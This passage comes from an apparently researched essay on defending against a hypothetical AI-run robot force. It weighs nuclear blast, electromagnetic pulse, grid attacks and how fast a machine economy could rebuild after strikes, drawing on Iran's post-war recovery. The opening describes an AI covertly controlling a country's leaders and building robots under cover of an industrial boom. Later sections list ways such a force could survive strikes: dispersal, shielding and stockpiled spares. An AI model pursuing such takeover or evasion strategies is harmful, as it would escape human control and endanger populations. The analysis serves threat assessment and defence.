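Turchin also describes how a large robot economy might grow without hiding its factories. An AI could take control of one country through human leaders who secretly followed its instructions, then have robots build more robots there. He guesses that this might take about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. The country would be most vulnerable to attack during that time, but other governments might see only an industrial boom. If they realised what was happening, they would have to decide whether to bomb a country full of people, and by then the AI might control that country's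 nuclear weapons.

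## Nuclear weapons and the electromagnetic pulse

Ordinary bombs have to hit each workshop or solar array separately, so a force that spreads over enough sites can outlast the bombers. A nuclear weapon affects a much larger area, either through blast and heat at the target or through an electromagnetic pulse from an explosion in space.

### Warheads and targets

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, estimates that the world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and the rest were retired and waiting to be dismantled. Only 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft. No single country could use the world's whole arsenal. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), in figures since updated for 2026, puts the American stockpile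 at about 3,700 warheads, with about 1,770 deployed.

There are more data centres than usable warheads. *Which Countries Have The Most Data Centers?* (Fleck, 2026) counts more than 11,700 from one directory, and 1440's *Explore a map of data centers worldwide* gives more than 12,250 from another. Power stations would add many more targets. Carbon Brief's *Tracking G7 climate progress with data from 116,095 power plants* describes a database of 116,095 power units, although one station can have several. Nobody has a comparable count of the factories that could make robot parts.

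If all nine nuclear-armed countries used every warhead in their stockpiles, one per data centre, about a fifth of the data centres would survive and no warheads would be left for the power stations. Some data centres are close enough together for one explosion to destroy several, but many of these clusters are near cities. Between 37% and 46% of the world's data centres are in the United States, depending on the directory, so an American president who tried this would have to aim many of the warheads at American soil.

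The targets aren't equally important, however. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in September 2026 that 86 tracked sites held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the tracked share at 46% on 3 December, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Destroying every tracked site would therefore leave about half of the world's AI computing, with a 90% range of 21% to 70%.

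If 100 large sites held half of a machine force's computing and 10,000 small sites held the other half, the first 100 warheads could destroy 50% of the computing. The next 100 would destroy only another 0.5%, and reaching 90% would take 8,000 warheads beyond the first 100.

Humans don't need nuclear weapons against the large sites, because ordinary explosives can disable a data centre, as Iran's drones showed. A nuclear warhead is more useful against a site that ordinary bombs can't reach, such as a factory deep underground. Kristensen and Korda mention a new American bomb, the B61-13, whose first unit came off the production line in 2025 and which the US government intends for "certain harder and large-area military targets". Humans would still need to know where the factory is to use a bomb like this against it.

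Nuclear blasts are a poor way to destroy small, scattered sites. The hypothetical solar-powered force described earlier had 100,000 arrays, and humans would have to destroy 90,000 of them to cut its electricity by 90%. If the arrays were spread evenly over a country the size of Ukraine, there would be one for every 6 square kilometres. A warhead that wrecked everything within 5 kilometres would destroy about 13 arrays. Humans would need nearly 7,000 warheads, about 70% of the world's stockpile, and would destroy most of the country along with the arrays.

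### How the pulse gets into a machine

An electromagnetic pulse could cover the same country with far fewer explosions. The most detailed public account of how it works is *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP)* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010), a technical report on the threat to the American electricity grid.

A nuclear explosion in space sends out gamma rays, a very energetic form of radiation. Those travelling downwards hit the air 20 to 40 kilometres above the ground and knock electrons out of its molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these electrons, which makes them give off a powerful burst of radio waves. The air stops the gamma rays, but the radio waves reach the ground almost at once.

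An explosion at ground level also produces a pulse, but in a different way. According to the textbook chapter *The Electromagnetic Pulse and Its Effects*, the ground makes the region of electrically charged air around the explosion lopsided, which produces a strong vertical current. Munroe notes that this pulse has a fairly short range.

Engineers divide the high-altitude pulse into three parts:

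- The *fast part* reaches its peak within a few billionths of a second and is over in about a millionth. Its field can reach 50,000 volts per metre.
- The *middle part* is much weaker and resembles the effect of nearby lightning. Tests and modelling suggest that it is little threat to the grid.
- The *slow part* lasts from a second to several minutes. It comes from the explosion disturbing the Earth's magnetic field, and it measures only tens of volts per *kilometre*.

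Any wire in the field acts as an antenna. In Vermeer's example, the fast part of the pulse at full strength would induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. Many chips run on less than 5 volts, so this could destroy them. The slow part would induce less than a thousandth of a volt in the same wire, but along a 200-kilometre power line, a field of 35 volts per kilometre adds up to 7,000 volts. This voltage drives a current through the transformers at the ends of the line, and the current can overheat them or make the grid unstable.

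A robot standing in a field would therefore have to survive only the fast part of the pulse, while the grid that charges it would have to survive both the fast and slow parts.

These calculations give a rough idea of the danger, but the real voltage also depends on the wire's direction and surroundings. Savage and colleagues say that shorter wires are generally better, but they reject the idea that equipment is safe if its wires are below some particular length.

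Savage and colleagues expect the pulse to affect probably only a small fraction of vehicles, contrary to the popular belief that it would stop every modern car. Cars don't have very long cables, and their metal bodies give some protection. They also reject the belief that the pulse would affect an electronic watch, which they consider much too small.

A humanoid robot's wires may run a metre or more from its computer to its hands and feet, which makes them longer than a watch's but shorter than a car's. A plastic or fabric cover wouldn't shield them from the pulse as a metal body would. A robot would be in more danger while charging, because the charger would connect it to the much longer wires of the grid.

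Robots in storage would probably survive the pulse best. Equipment is more vulnerable when it is running, because the pulse can cause a fault that lets the machine's own power supply damage it. A force that kept some robots switched off in metal shipping containers would have a reserve that the pulse might barely damage.

Savage and colleagues assessed the cars of 2010, and nobody has published a test of a humanoid robot or robotaxi in a full-strength pulse. Newer machines contain more electronics, but they don't necessarily have longer wires.

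### How many explosions?

A single explosion could send a pulse over more than a million square kilometres, but Vermeer calculates that most of that area would get less than half the peak field. Only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of South Korea, would get more than 75% of the peak. A bigger bomb wouldn't help much, because the peak field levels off at around 50,000 volts per metre.

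Vermeer estimates that if each explosion affected 100,000 square kilometres, it would take 50 to 100 to cover the contiguous United States. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. By the same arithmetic, covering all of it would take 1,500, or most of the warheads the United States has deployed.

Humans could cover the Ukraine-sized country and its 100,000 solar arrays with the pulses from about six explosions, compared with nearly 7,000 explosions if they relied on blast. The pulse would therefore solve much of the problem of reach, and humans wouldn't have to know where the arrays were. But unlike a blast, a pulse isn't certain to destroy the arrays it reaches.

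Buildings weaken the pulse. According to Vermeer, a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field about tenfold, so the one-centimetre wire would pick up 50 volts instead of 500. Brick and concrete give less but still significant protection. Many modern devices also have built-in protection against static shocks, which would help, though it is hard to predict how much.

Vermeer thinks that large data centres may be especially well shielded because of how companies build them. If so, the pulse would do the least damage to the computers that humans most wanted to destroy, although it might still cut off their electricity. A machine force could also add its own shielding, since putting a metal box around a computer is much easier than burying a factory.

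Humans might also have to wait between explosions, because each one leaves the upper air electrically charged, and the air has to recover before another explosion can produce a full pulse. Vermeer says nobody knows how long this takes. During any wait, the machines could unplug their robots, switch some of them off and move others under cover.

Vermeer considers this uncertainty practically impossible to resolve, because the only way to find out what a pulse would do to a modern country is to set one off.

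### Starfish Prime

Late in the evening of 8 July 1962, Hawaiian time, the United States exploded a thermonuclear warhead 400 kilometres above Johnston Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. Honolulu was about 1,400 kilometres away.

About 30 strings of streetlights went out in Hawaii. *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?* (Vittitoe, 1989) estimates that this was about 1% of the lights. A severe storm typically knocked out about four strings. The only parts that failed were fuses, each made of two small lead discs separated by a thin plastic washer. Repair crews usually fixed this kind of fuse by filing the discs and putting them back.

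Vittitoe studied one of the circuits, a loop of wire more than 900 metres long, to find out whether the pulse was responsible. The loop happened to lie at an angle that let the voltage build up as the pulse swept along it. Vittitoe calculated that the voltage would have been just about enough to make the fuse fail, which would explain why most of the other circuits survived. *Sixty Years After, Physicists Model Electromagnetic Pulse of a Once-Secret Nuclear Test* (Boatman, 2022) reports that the explosion also cut communications between Kauai and the other islands.

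A pulse today could put out more than 1% of the lights. Savage and colleagues point out that Honolulu was far from the explosion and received a much weaker field than the worst case. Hawaii also had no transmission lines long enough to pick up much of the slow part of the pulse, and the delicate electronics in use today hardly existed then. Similar Soviet tests over Kazakhstan in 1961 and 1962 reportedly damaged communications, power supplies and safety devices.

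The streetlight failures in Honolulu after Starfish Prime support the idea that long wires are the weak point. But the streetlights had no chips, so the test doesn't establish how well a robot, with its short wires and sensitive chips, would withstand a pulse.

The test did more damage in space. It released high-energy electrons that became trapped in the Earth's magnetic field, and Boatman reports that it damaged at least a third of the 24 satellites then in orbit. A machine force that had moved its computers into orbit might therefore be more vulnerable to such an explosion than one that kept them in a metal building. Humans would probably lose many of their own satellites too.

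### Tests on the American grid

The most thorough recent tests were on grid equipment. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which American electricity companies help to fund, studied the pulse with 63 of those companies for three years and published its findings in April 2019.

Much of the work was on digital relays, the devices that detect a fault on a power line and disconnect it. *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (Horton, 2019) describes how researchers exposed relays to a strong field and also sent voltage pulses into the wires connected to them. The relays withstood the field better than expected but failed at lower voltages than expected when the pulse came through the wires. Modelling also showed that the wires would pick up more voltage than expected. A metal control building with all six sides closed protected the relays adequately from the field.

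A robot that isn't plugged in is exposed mainly to the pulse's electromagnetic field, while a charging robot is also exposed to surges from the power lines.

EPRI estimated that a single explosion could damage or disrupt relays at about 5% of the places where transmission lines end in one of America's large interconnected grids, or 15% if the field was twice as strong. Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report* reports that the fast and slow parts together could black out a region but, according to EPRI, not the whole country. EPRI expected little damage to large transformers, which are slow and difficult to replace. It thought the grid would recover about as fast as after other large blackouts, but only if companies had already installed protection against the fast part.

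The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, whose members come from the military, government, universities and industry, strongly disagreed. In a review in OTH Journal, it objected that EPRI had studied only the transmission grid, not the power stations or the local lines that bring electricity to customers. EPRI had also assumed a single weapon and, in the group's view, fields weaker than an attacker could produce.

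The two sides also disagreed about how much voltage relays could withstand. A commission set up by the US Congress had found that relays malfunctioned at 3,000 to 5,000 volts, while those EPRI tested didn't malfunction until between 15,000 and 80,000 volts. EPRI didn't name the relay models it tested, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had chosen unusually tough relays.

The Task Force's best argument is that small failures can spread across a grid. In 2003, a few overgrown trees touched power lines in the American Midwest and caused a blackout that cut off about 50 million people and 70,000 megawatts of demand. EPRI predicted that a nuclear pulse over the same grid would cut off only about 40% as much demand. That is hard to believe, because the pulse would make relays fail at thousands of places at once.

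EPRI's *Updated Late-Time High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (E3 HEMP) Transformer Thermal Assessment* (2022) rechecked its earlier findings using 89 models of how transformers heat up, instead of the earlier five, and a new description, based on government data, of the slow part of the pulse. The new field peaked higher, at 50 volts per kilometre instead of 35, but it put only 8 transformers at risk in the worst case. The old field put 49 at risk in the same models because it covered a much larger area. EPRI again concluded that the pulse was unlikely to destroy hundreds of transformers immediately.

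This answers part of the criticism, since a stronger peak did not cause more damage. But the study still assumed one explosion and didn't cover relays, power stations or how failures spread. The Task Force also believes the peak could reach 85 volts per kilometre.

EPRI's critics were worried about defending the grid, so their objections are encouraging for anyone who wants to attack it. Humans fighting machines could use dozens of weapons, and could then reasonably expect at least a regional blackout. If most large transformers survived, however, the machines could restore the grid by replacing relays and other electronics. They would need spare parts and, for now, people to install them.

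Robots with charged batteries would keep running when the power went out, as they would after ordinary bombing. Any generators and solar panels that survived the pulse could recharge them.

### Robots and people in a nuclear explosion

The blast from a warhead exploding close to the ground would destroy nearby robots and people alike. Farther out, robots would have some advantages. The heat can badly burn bare skin several kilometres from a large explosion, where it might only scorch a robot's casing. Blast also kills many people by collapsing buildings or throwing glass and debris at them. A robot can't bleed to death, but the same debris could smash its cameras or jam its joints, and a collapsed building would trap it too.

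Radiation can kill people at doses that leave many ordinary chips working. A dose of 4 to 5 grays (the unit of absorbed radiation) kills about half of the people who receive it and aren't treated. Ordinary chips vary widely in how much they tolerate, but many still work after 50 grays or more, and manufacturers can make special chips that withstand far higher doses.

After a nuclear explosion at ground level, radioactive dust falls back over a large area. As a rule of thumb, its radiation falls to a tenth each time the hours since the explosion increase sevenfold. If the dust in a town gives off 10 grays an hour one hour after the explosion, the rate drops to 1 gray an hour by seven hours and to about 0.1 by two days.

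Someone standing outside in that town from the end of the first hour would absorb 5 grays in about 40 minutes. A robot beside them that stayed for two weeks would absorb about 34 grays, which many ordinary chips could survive. The robot also wouldn't breathe in the dust or need clean water or food. Heavy fallout could therefore let robots hold a town that people couldn't enter without protection.

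Intense radiation can disable robots, but people can't safely stay in it for long either. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Soviet crews tried to use robots to clear radioactive debris from the roof of the power station. Several broke down, so the authorities sent up thousands of men to shovel it away, each of whom could stay for only a minute or two. In 2017, operators had to withdraw a robot from a wrecked reactor at Fukushima after about two hours because radiation was ruining its camera. A person there would have received a fatal dose within minutes.

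These were some of the most radioactive places on Earth, and fallout over a whole country would be much weaker almost everywhere. Humans trying to stop robots with radiation would kill themselves long before the dose was high enough to reliably destroy electronics.

### Was Munroe right?

Munroe suggested that nuclear weapons could be more dangerous to robots than to people. Blast is about equally dangerous to both, and heat and fallout are more dangerous to people, so his argument depends entirely on the electromagnetic pulse.

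He is right that the pulse does far more damage to electronics than to people. Savage and colleagues explain that even if someone were touching a large piece of metal when the pulse arrived, the current wouldn't penetrate the body. An explosion in space also causes no blast damage on the ground and very little fallout. Considering only these direct effects, a person standing in a field would fare better than a robot.

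But the evidence doesn't support Munroe's other claim, that a few lucky explosions could wipe out the machines almost completely. Covering just a tenth of the world's land with a strong field would take about 150 explosions. If robots are as hard to damage as Savage and colleagues think cars are, most of those in the field would survive. A force of a million that lost a tenth of its robots would still have 900,000, and the explosions might also leave people without working phones.

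If the machines depended on remote help, the pulse could disable their communications network and so stop far more robots than it damaged directly. It would also do more damage if nearly all the robots were plugged in when it arrived. But humans couldn't be confident of either condition, and the machines could prepare for both.

The pulse would also hit the power and communications that people need to fight back. Vermeer warns that crippling people in this way would be extremely counterproductive if the AI survived in shielded robots or could restore itself from backups.

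### Other countries might shoot back

To carry out a pulse attack that reached around the world, the United States would have to explode nuclear weapons above other countries. Vermeer argues that unless those countries had agreed to the plan beforehand, the attack would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war. A general would expect an enemy to use a pulse to knock out communications and power just before the main attack. Vermeer thinks even America's partners might respond in kind.

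According to Kristensen and Korda, between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert on ballistic missiles, ready to launch quickly. Nearly all of them belong to Russia and the United States. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries, so a government that saw one coming would have only minutes to decide why it had been launched.

Exploding the weapons only above one's own territory would reduce this danger but not remove it. Other countries could still detect the missile launches, and the pulse can cross borders. In an example from EPRI, one explosion affects about 3 million square miles, roughly the area of the contiguous United States.

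The obvious solution, warning the other governments first, would be hard to carry out convincingly during a robot uprising. The message would have to travel through computers, and whoever received it would know that a hostile AI might have forged it. Munroe similarly points out that a human may have to turn the key to launch a nuclear weapon, but the order comes through computers, which could display a false one.

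Kristensen and Korda report that AI already contributes to many of the systems that nuclear-armed countries use to command their weapons. Analysts assume it mainly does supporting jobs, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance, rather than making launch decisions. Governments keep the details secret, so no country can be sure how well the others would resist a deception. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons also expired in February 2026, ending the official data that each side published about its forces.

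Vermeer concludes that a pulse attack would be highly unattractive except in the most extreme circumstances. It would make more sense if all nine nuclear-armed governments had agreed in advance on when to use one and how to prove that a warning was genuine, but there is no public sign that they have begun to discuss this.

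## How fast the machines could rebuild

A machine force might recover from a strike that leaves part of it working. Repairs can take hours, as on much of Ukraine's grid, or months, as at Amazon's data centres. If the machines could build their own robots and factories, their recovery would depend mainly on how much of their industry survived and how quickly they could rebuild the rest.

### A formula for recovery

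The surviving fraction, *s*, is the share of a base that still works after a strike. The doubling time, *D*, is how long a stock of robots and factories takes to build as much again. Undisturbed growth over a time *t* multiplies the stock by 2^(*t*/*D*), so a force cut to the fraction *s* is back at its original size when *s* × 2^(*t*/*D*) = 1. Solving for *t* gives:

recovery time = *D* × log₂(1/*s*)

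The logarithm is the number of times the force must double to regain its original size. A force cut to half must double once, and a force cut to a tenth must double about 3.3 times. If each doubling takes a year, the first force would recover in one year and the second in about 3.3 years.

| Share that survives | Doubling time of 6 months | Doubling time of 1 year | Doubling time of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
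| 96% | 11 days | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 50% | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| 10% | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 1% | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |

These figures are only an illustration, but they show why a very thorough strike can delay the machines less than an attacker might hope. Destroying 99% of a force's industry instead of 90% leaves a tenth as much standing but only doubles the delay.

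To keep the force shrinking, humans would have to strike again before it recovered. Suppose it has 1,000 factories, doubles them every year, and loses half in each strike. If humans strike every six months, the 500 surviving factories grow to about 707 before the next strike cuts them to 354, and the force halves every year. If humans strike every 18 months, the 500 survivors grow to about 1,414 before the next strike cuts them to 707, so the force keeps growing despite the strikes.

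Dispersal makes the intervals much shorter. In the earlier example of 500 workshops, forty strikes destroyed only about twenty, or 4%. With a one-year doubling time, the machines would replace those in three weeks. Humans would have to destroy about 340 workshops a year, almost one a day, to keep the number from rising. A modern air force has enough weapons for that, but it would have to find another workshop almost every day.

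The formula holds only if the force puts everything into rebuilding. A force that was also replacing robots lost in battle would take longer. It would recover sooner if much of the damage was repairable, as it was in Schweinfurt. The surviving fraction should therefore include whatever the force can quickly put back to work. An attacker may not be able to judge that from photographs of collapsed roofs.

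### When one missing part holds up everything

The formula also assumes that the strike destroyed the same proportion of every kind of equipment. Suppose instead that it destroyed only a tenth of the force's equipment, but that tenth included every large transformer supplying its factories. With a one-year doubling time, the formula gives a recovery time of eight weeks. But the factories can't run without transformers, so recovery would take at least as long as replacing them.

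Large transformers take years to get even in peacetime. A survey reported by Power Magazine found that in mid-2025 American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 weeks for a generator step-up transformer, which connects a power station to the grid. ColoradoBiz reports that by early 2026 the wait for step-up transformers had passed 160 weeks, or more than three years. Analysts quoted by pv magazine (2026) put the longest waits for high-capacity units at four years.

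Much of that time is spent waiting in a queue, though. Demand for generator step-up transformers rose by 274% between 2019 and 2025, and data centres and power companies are competing for the same factory slots. A machine force that had captured a transformer factory could put its own order first, and might have its transformers in months. If humans had also destroyed the factory, the force would have to rebuild it first.

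Chip factories take years to build even for the most experienced company. TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started mass production there at the end of 2024, about three and a half years later. Its factory in Kumamoto, Japan, took a little over two and a half years, with crews working around the clock. Both projects could order specialised machines from suppliers that were not under attack.

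A force could prepare for such delays by storing spares. A few transformers in a warehouse could cut a wait of years to the weeks needed to move and connect them. Stored chips would keep robot production going for a while. The best bottleneck to attack is therefore something slow to make that the force hasn't stockpiled, but an attacker would have difficulty knowing what is in storage.

### How quickly could robots build robots?

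Nobody has measured the doubling time of a robot economy, because none exists. The best-known estimates come from researchers who study how AI could speed up economic growth. They assume *full automation*, meaning that machines can do all the work needed to build more machines.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar made one of these estimates in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note they describe as rough. Forethought is an organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. Davidson and Hadshar assumed today's physical technology, controlled by cheap and capable AI, and estimated the doubling time in two ways.

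Davidson and Hadshar began their estimate with factories. In 2022, American manufacturers produced output worth nearly half as much as their buildings and equipment. If all of that output had been new buildings and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years. They think AI could make the same equipment two to four times as productive, which would shorten the doubling time to about a year or less.

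They then calculated how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and got twice as much done per hour would produce $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to build, it would pay for itself in five months. But a rapidly growing robot population would also need new factories, which are expensive to build quickly. After allowing for this, and for AI making design and management cheaper, they again got about a year or less.

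Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this second method, and they are also unsure about their overall answer. They give a first doubling time of "on the order of a year" in the main text but end the appendix with "a few years". For comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

Later doublings could be faster, because manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. They suggest that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These animals show that something with a brain can multiply that quickly, but robots, unlike animals, need factories to make their chips.

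Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, made a more detailed estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). The paper uses input-output tables, the government records of what each American industry buys from every other. Making steel takes ore, coal and electricity, and making machinery takes steel and electronics. Each industry's output has to cover the materials that other industries use up, the replacement of worn-out equipment, and new equipment for growth. Binder calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together without any running short of inputs.

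With free labour and factories working their present hours, the economy would double in 1.1 years. Binder then added the cost of robots and computers to replace the workers, the rising cost of mining and fuel, and the delay before new factories are ready. With these included and factories working around the clock, the economy would double in nine months to 1.2 years, depending on how much the factories stopped for maintenance. Making the robots and computing ten times as expensive only lengthened the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1, at present working hours and before adding the mining costs and building delays.

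These speeds assume an economy that puts all its output into growth. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. Binder was describing an economy that also provides for people, but a machine force that spent half its output on weapons would slow down in the same way. If a strike cut that force's economy to a tenth of its size, recovery would take about five and a half years.

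Scattered solar arrays would be hardest to bomb, but relying on them would slow a force's rebuilding. Binder finds that an economy run entirely on solar panels and batteries would double in about a year and a half, compared with less than 11 months using fossil fuels and ignoring depletion and building delays. In the fourth part of the series, Binder calls energy the sector with the tightest bottleneck under current technology.

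The estimates also describe an economy already organised for growth. Machinery makes up about 1% of American output today but would need to make up about 17% in such an economy. According to the second part of the series, the United States can't switch at once because it doesn't make enough machinery and metal. Binder expects the first doubling of overall production to take several years, and electricity generation alone to need about four. A machine force that captured an ordinary industrial country would start with the same shortages, and bombing would worsen them.

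Better production methods, however, would shorten the doubling time. In the third part, Binder assumes factories can use cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and the best methods from any period since 1947, and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

### Doubts about the estimates

Full automation is the most important assumption behind these estimates, which cover how fast a fully automated economy could grow but don't predict when anyone will build one. Binder wrote in August 2026 that AI systems were not close to matching people at all cognitive work. Robots also can't yet maintain a power station or a mine by themselves, and Lee and Cotra's forecasts of when they could do so differ by decades.

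Most economists expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth. Binder replies that they are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, which may be right but is a claim about technology. One commentator, who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thought the analyses showed that explosive growth was possible but gave very little evidence of how likely it was.

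Others worry that the models leave out bottlenecks. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* points out that new ones may appear soon after AI replaces human labour. A reader commenting on the first part of Binder's series suggested that advanced chip production might be the hardest thing to double every year, but still expected fairly fast growth overall.

Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour, because the workers freed from the other nineteen tasks could move to the remaining one. This is reasonable for a peaceful economy, but in a robot uprising most of those workers would oppose the machines.

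A one-year doubling time is therefore reasonable for testing a plan against a future, fully automated force, but it is much too fast for a force built from the robots of 2026. That force would recover mostly by repairing damage, assembling stored parts and getting help from people, so Iran's recovery from bombing is a better guide to how it would rebuild.

### What Iran rebuilt

Israel bombed Iran's missile industry for 12 days in June 2025, and on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger campaign. By 6 April, American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets of all kinds, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). In *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production* (2026), former CIA analyst Lamson counts more than 40 ballistic missile industry sites, almost 20 cruise missile sites and more than 20 drone sites attacked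 between 2024 and 2026. Lamson notes that the attackers concentrated on bottlenecks such as guidance and propulsion.

In April, the US Department of War announced that its forces had struck every factory in Iran that made Shahed attack drones and destroyed more than 80% of the country's missile facilities. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces in the region, told Congress that they had destroyed 90% of Iran's defence industry and that Iran couldn't rebuild its forces for years.

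Cohen and Bertrand report in *Iran rebuilding military industrial base faster than expected, already producing drones* that Iran restarted some drone production during the six-week ceasefire that began in early April. According to some American intelligence estimates, Iran could fully restore its drone attack capability in as little as six months. One official told them that Iran had "exceeded all timelines" for rebuilding, and another source thought the damage had set the country back by months, not years.

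Cohen and Bertrand report that about half of Iran's drone capability had survived, and that the estimated share of surviving missile launchers rose from half to two-thirds, partly because crews used the ceasefire to dig out buried launchers. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Drone Strategy (Part 2)* describes drone production spread across small workshops, university laboratories and front companies, and estimates that Iran could launch mass drone attacks again within six to twelve months. CSIS's *Preventing Iran's Military Reconstitution* cites leaked company documents alleging that every drone plant had two replacement sites ready.

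Iran's missiles were harder to replace, because most need solid fuel or specialised liquid-fuel engines. Making solid fuel requires planetary mixers, large machines whose blades circle a central point to blend the ingredients evenly. In the 2025 war, Israel appears to have aimed at the buildings that held them. Three months later, satellite images showed Iran repairing those buildings, but the mixers were probably still missing, according to an AP report (Gambrell, 2025). Before the war, Iran had been on course to make more than 200 solid-fuel missiles a month.

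The shortage didn't stop Iran for long. By November 2025, experts quoted in The War Zone's *Iran Ramping Up Missile Production As Another Potential War With Israel Looms* believed missile production was rising again. Iran may have bought new mixers, repaired old ones or relied on fuel it had already made.

The damage in 2026 was worse than in 2025. *Iranian Missile Production Infrastructure After Epic Fury*, by Lair, Hosford and colleagues, uses satellite images to examine Iran's three largest missile production sites. In October, about six months after the attacks on the industry stopped, the fuel plants at all three were still out of action and full of rubble. After the 2025 war, Iran had largely repaired the visible damage at one of the sites in four or five months. Lair and colleagues think Iran could get any one site working within a year if it concentrated on that site and could obtain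 the equipment.

Even so, Iran is making missiles. *How Iran can still build missiles* (Croucher, 2026) reports that a Western official put its output at up to 50 a month in November, about half the rate before the 2026 war. Croucher says Iran is using parts it stockpiled before the war and others it can still buy abroad. *Iran races to rebuild missile arsenal* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) reports that an Israeli research centre found Iran's final assembly had largely survived, but its production of raw materials, engine parts and warheads remained very low.

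Lamson thinks Iran could assemble hundreds or even thousands of missiles and drones from finished components without rebuilding the industry that made them. Output will fall when the stored parts run out unless Iran can buy or make more, but until then it can look from a distance as if the industry has recovered.

Estimates of the total arsenal are also uncertain. According to an Israeli assessment cited by Vilches Arguello, Iran has more than 1,700 missiles that can reach Israel, about 800 fewer than before the 2026 war. At 50 a month, replacing those 800 would take 16 months. American intelligence estimates, with low confidence, that Iran has 1,500 to 2,500 ballistic missiles in total. In October, Western officials said Iran had rebuilt its missile and drone factories, but the White House disputed this (Ben Ari, 2026, *Iran rebuilds missile and drone factories, replenishes arsenal despite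 US-Israeli strikes*).

### Help from abroad

Cohen and Bertrand's sources attribute Iran's recovery to support from Russia and China and to strikes that did less damage than the attackers had hoped. China denies supplying missile components. Intelligence assessments described in Bloomberg's *How Iran used US ceasefire to replenish its depleted missile stockpiles* (2026) suggest that Iran also added Russian-made weapons to its arsenal during the truce. The Washington Institute's analyst thinks Iran couldn't rebuild its drone industry at the speed and scale it wants without help from Russia and China.

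Iran's recovery therefore doesn't follow the formula, because its surviving workshops weren't building copies of themselves. They were assembling drones with parts from elsewhere, so their output depended on deliveries. If half of Iran's drone capability survived and restoring the rest took six months, the formula would give a doubling time of six months, but a smaller surviving industry could have recovered just as fast with enough outside help.

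A machine force at war with every country would have no Russia or China to supply it. Iran's drone workshops show how quickly it could assemble simple weapons while its stored parts lasted, but the fuel plants better indicate how slowly it might replace the heavy equipment used to make them. If the force had human allies, or controlled an industrial country that its attackers were unwilling to bomb, its recovery could be much more like Iran's.

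### What a pause is worth

A strike that doesn't end a war can still give humans time. That time is useful only if they spend it finding the surviving machines, occupying sites or preparing to strike again, because the machines will be rebuilding in the meantime.

Iran and its enemies used the 2026 lull in fighting to rearm. The Media Line reports that Iran reopened 50 of 69 entrances at 18 underground missile facilities, while the United States, Israel and the Gulf states ordered new weapons and interceptors. Dovhaniuk's *Bloomberg: Iran is capable of producing about 50 ballistic missiles per month* reports that the two sides agreed in June to stop fighting for 60 days but were exchanging fire again by 8 July. Hindustan Times' *Iran can produce 50 ballistic missiles a month* reports that President Trump ruled out further military action in November, though a blockade of Iran continued. A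 blockade slows recovery by keeping out foreign parts, but it would do little to a force that made its own parts.

Suppose a strike leaves a machine force with 100 of its 1,000 factories, and it can double that number every year. If humans do nothing more, it will be back to 1,000 in 3.3 years. If they find and destroy half of its factories every year, new factories only replace the losses, and the total stays at about 100. If they destroy three-quarters every year, the total halves each year, and after seven years fewer than one factory is left on average.

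Humans gain the most by destroying factories early in the pause, because a factory destroyed the day after the strike would otherwise have grown into ten by the end of the 3.3 years. Humans should therefore start preparing for the search before the bombing. The four-month gap in the raids on Schweinfurt gave Germany's ball-bearing makers time to disperse.

Unlike bombers, soldiers on the ground can check whether the machines under a collapsed roof still work, take away the ones that do, and follow delivery records to other sites. Occupation also prevents rebuilding for as long as the soldiers stay. But they would have to get past the surviving robots, which could inflict heavy casualties if many of them were charged.

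If the strike only cuts off power or coordination, the pause may last hours or days instead of years. That would leave no time to raise an army or search a country, so humans would need troops already close enough to capture the stalled robots, or at least remove their batteries, before power or coordination returned.

Humans would also have to replace the weapons they used. An American think tank's analysis of the 2026 war, reported in PBS's *U.S. will need years to replenish stockpiles of advanced weapons*, found that the United States needs years to rebuild its stocks of Tomahawk cruise missiles and Patriot and THAAD interceptors. Suppose humans used up their best weapons on a first strike and needed three years to replace them. If the machine force doubled every year, it would be back to 80% of its original size by then if the strike had cut it to a tenth, and twice its original size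 if the strike had cut it to a quarter.

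## Electricity and internet that humans and machines share

Until a machine force builds its own power supply and communications network, it has to charge its robots from the public electricity grid and send its messages over the public internet. People need both too, so cutting them off will also cut off people's water, phones and food deliveries. This will do the machines a lot of damage if they depend heavily on the shared services, but they will keep running if they have their own.

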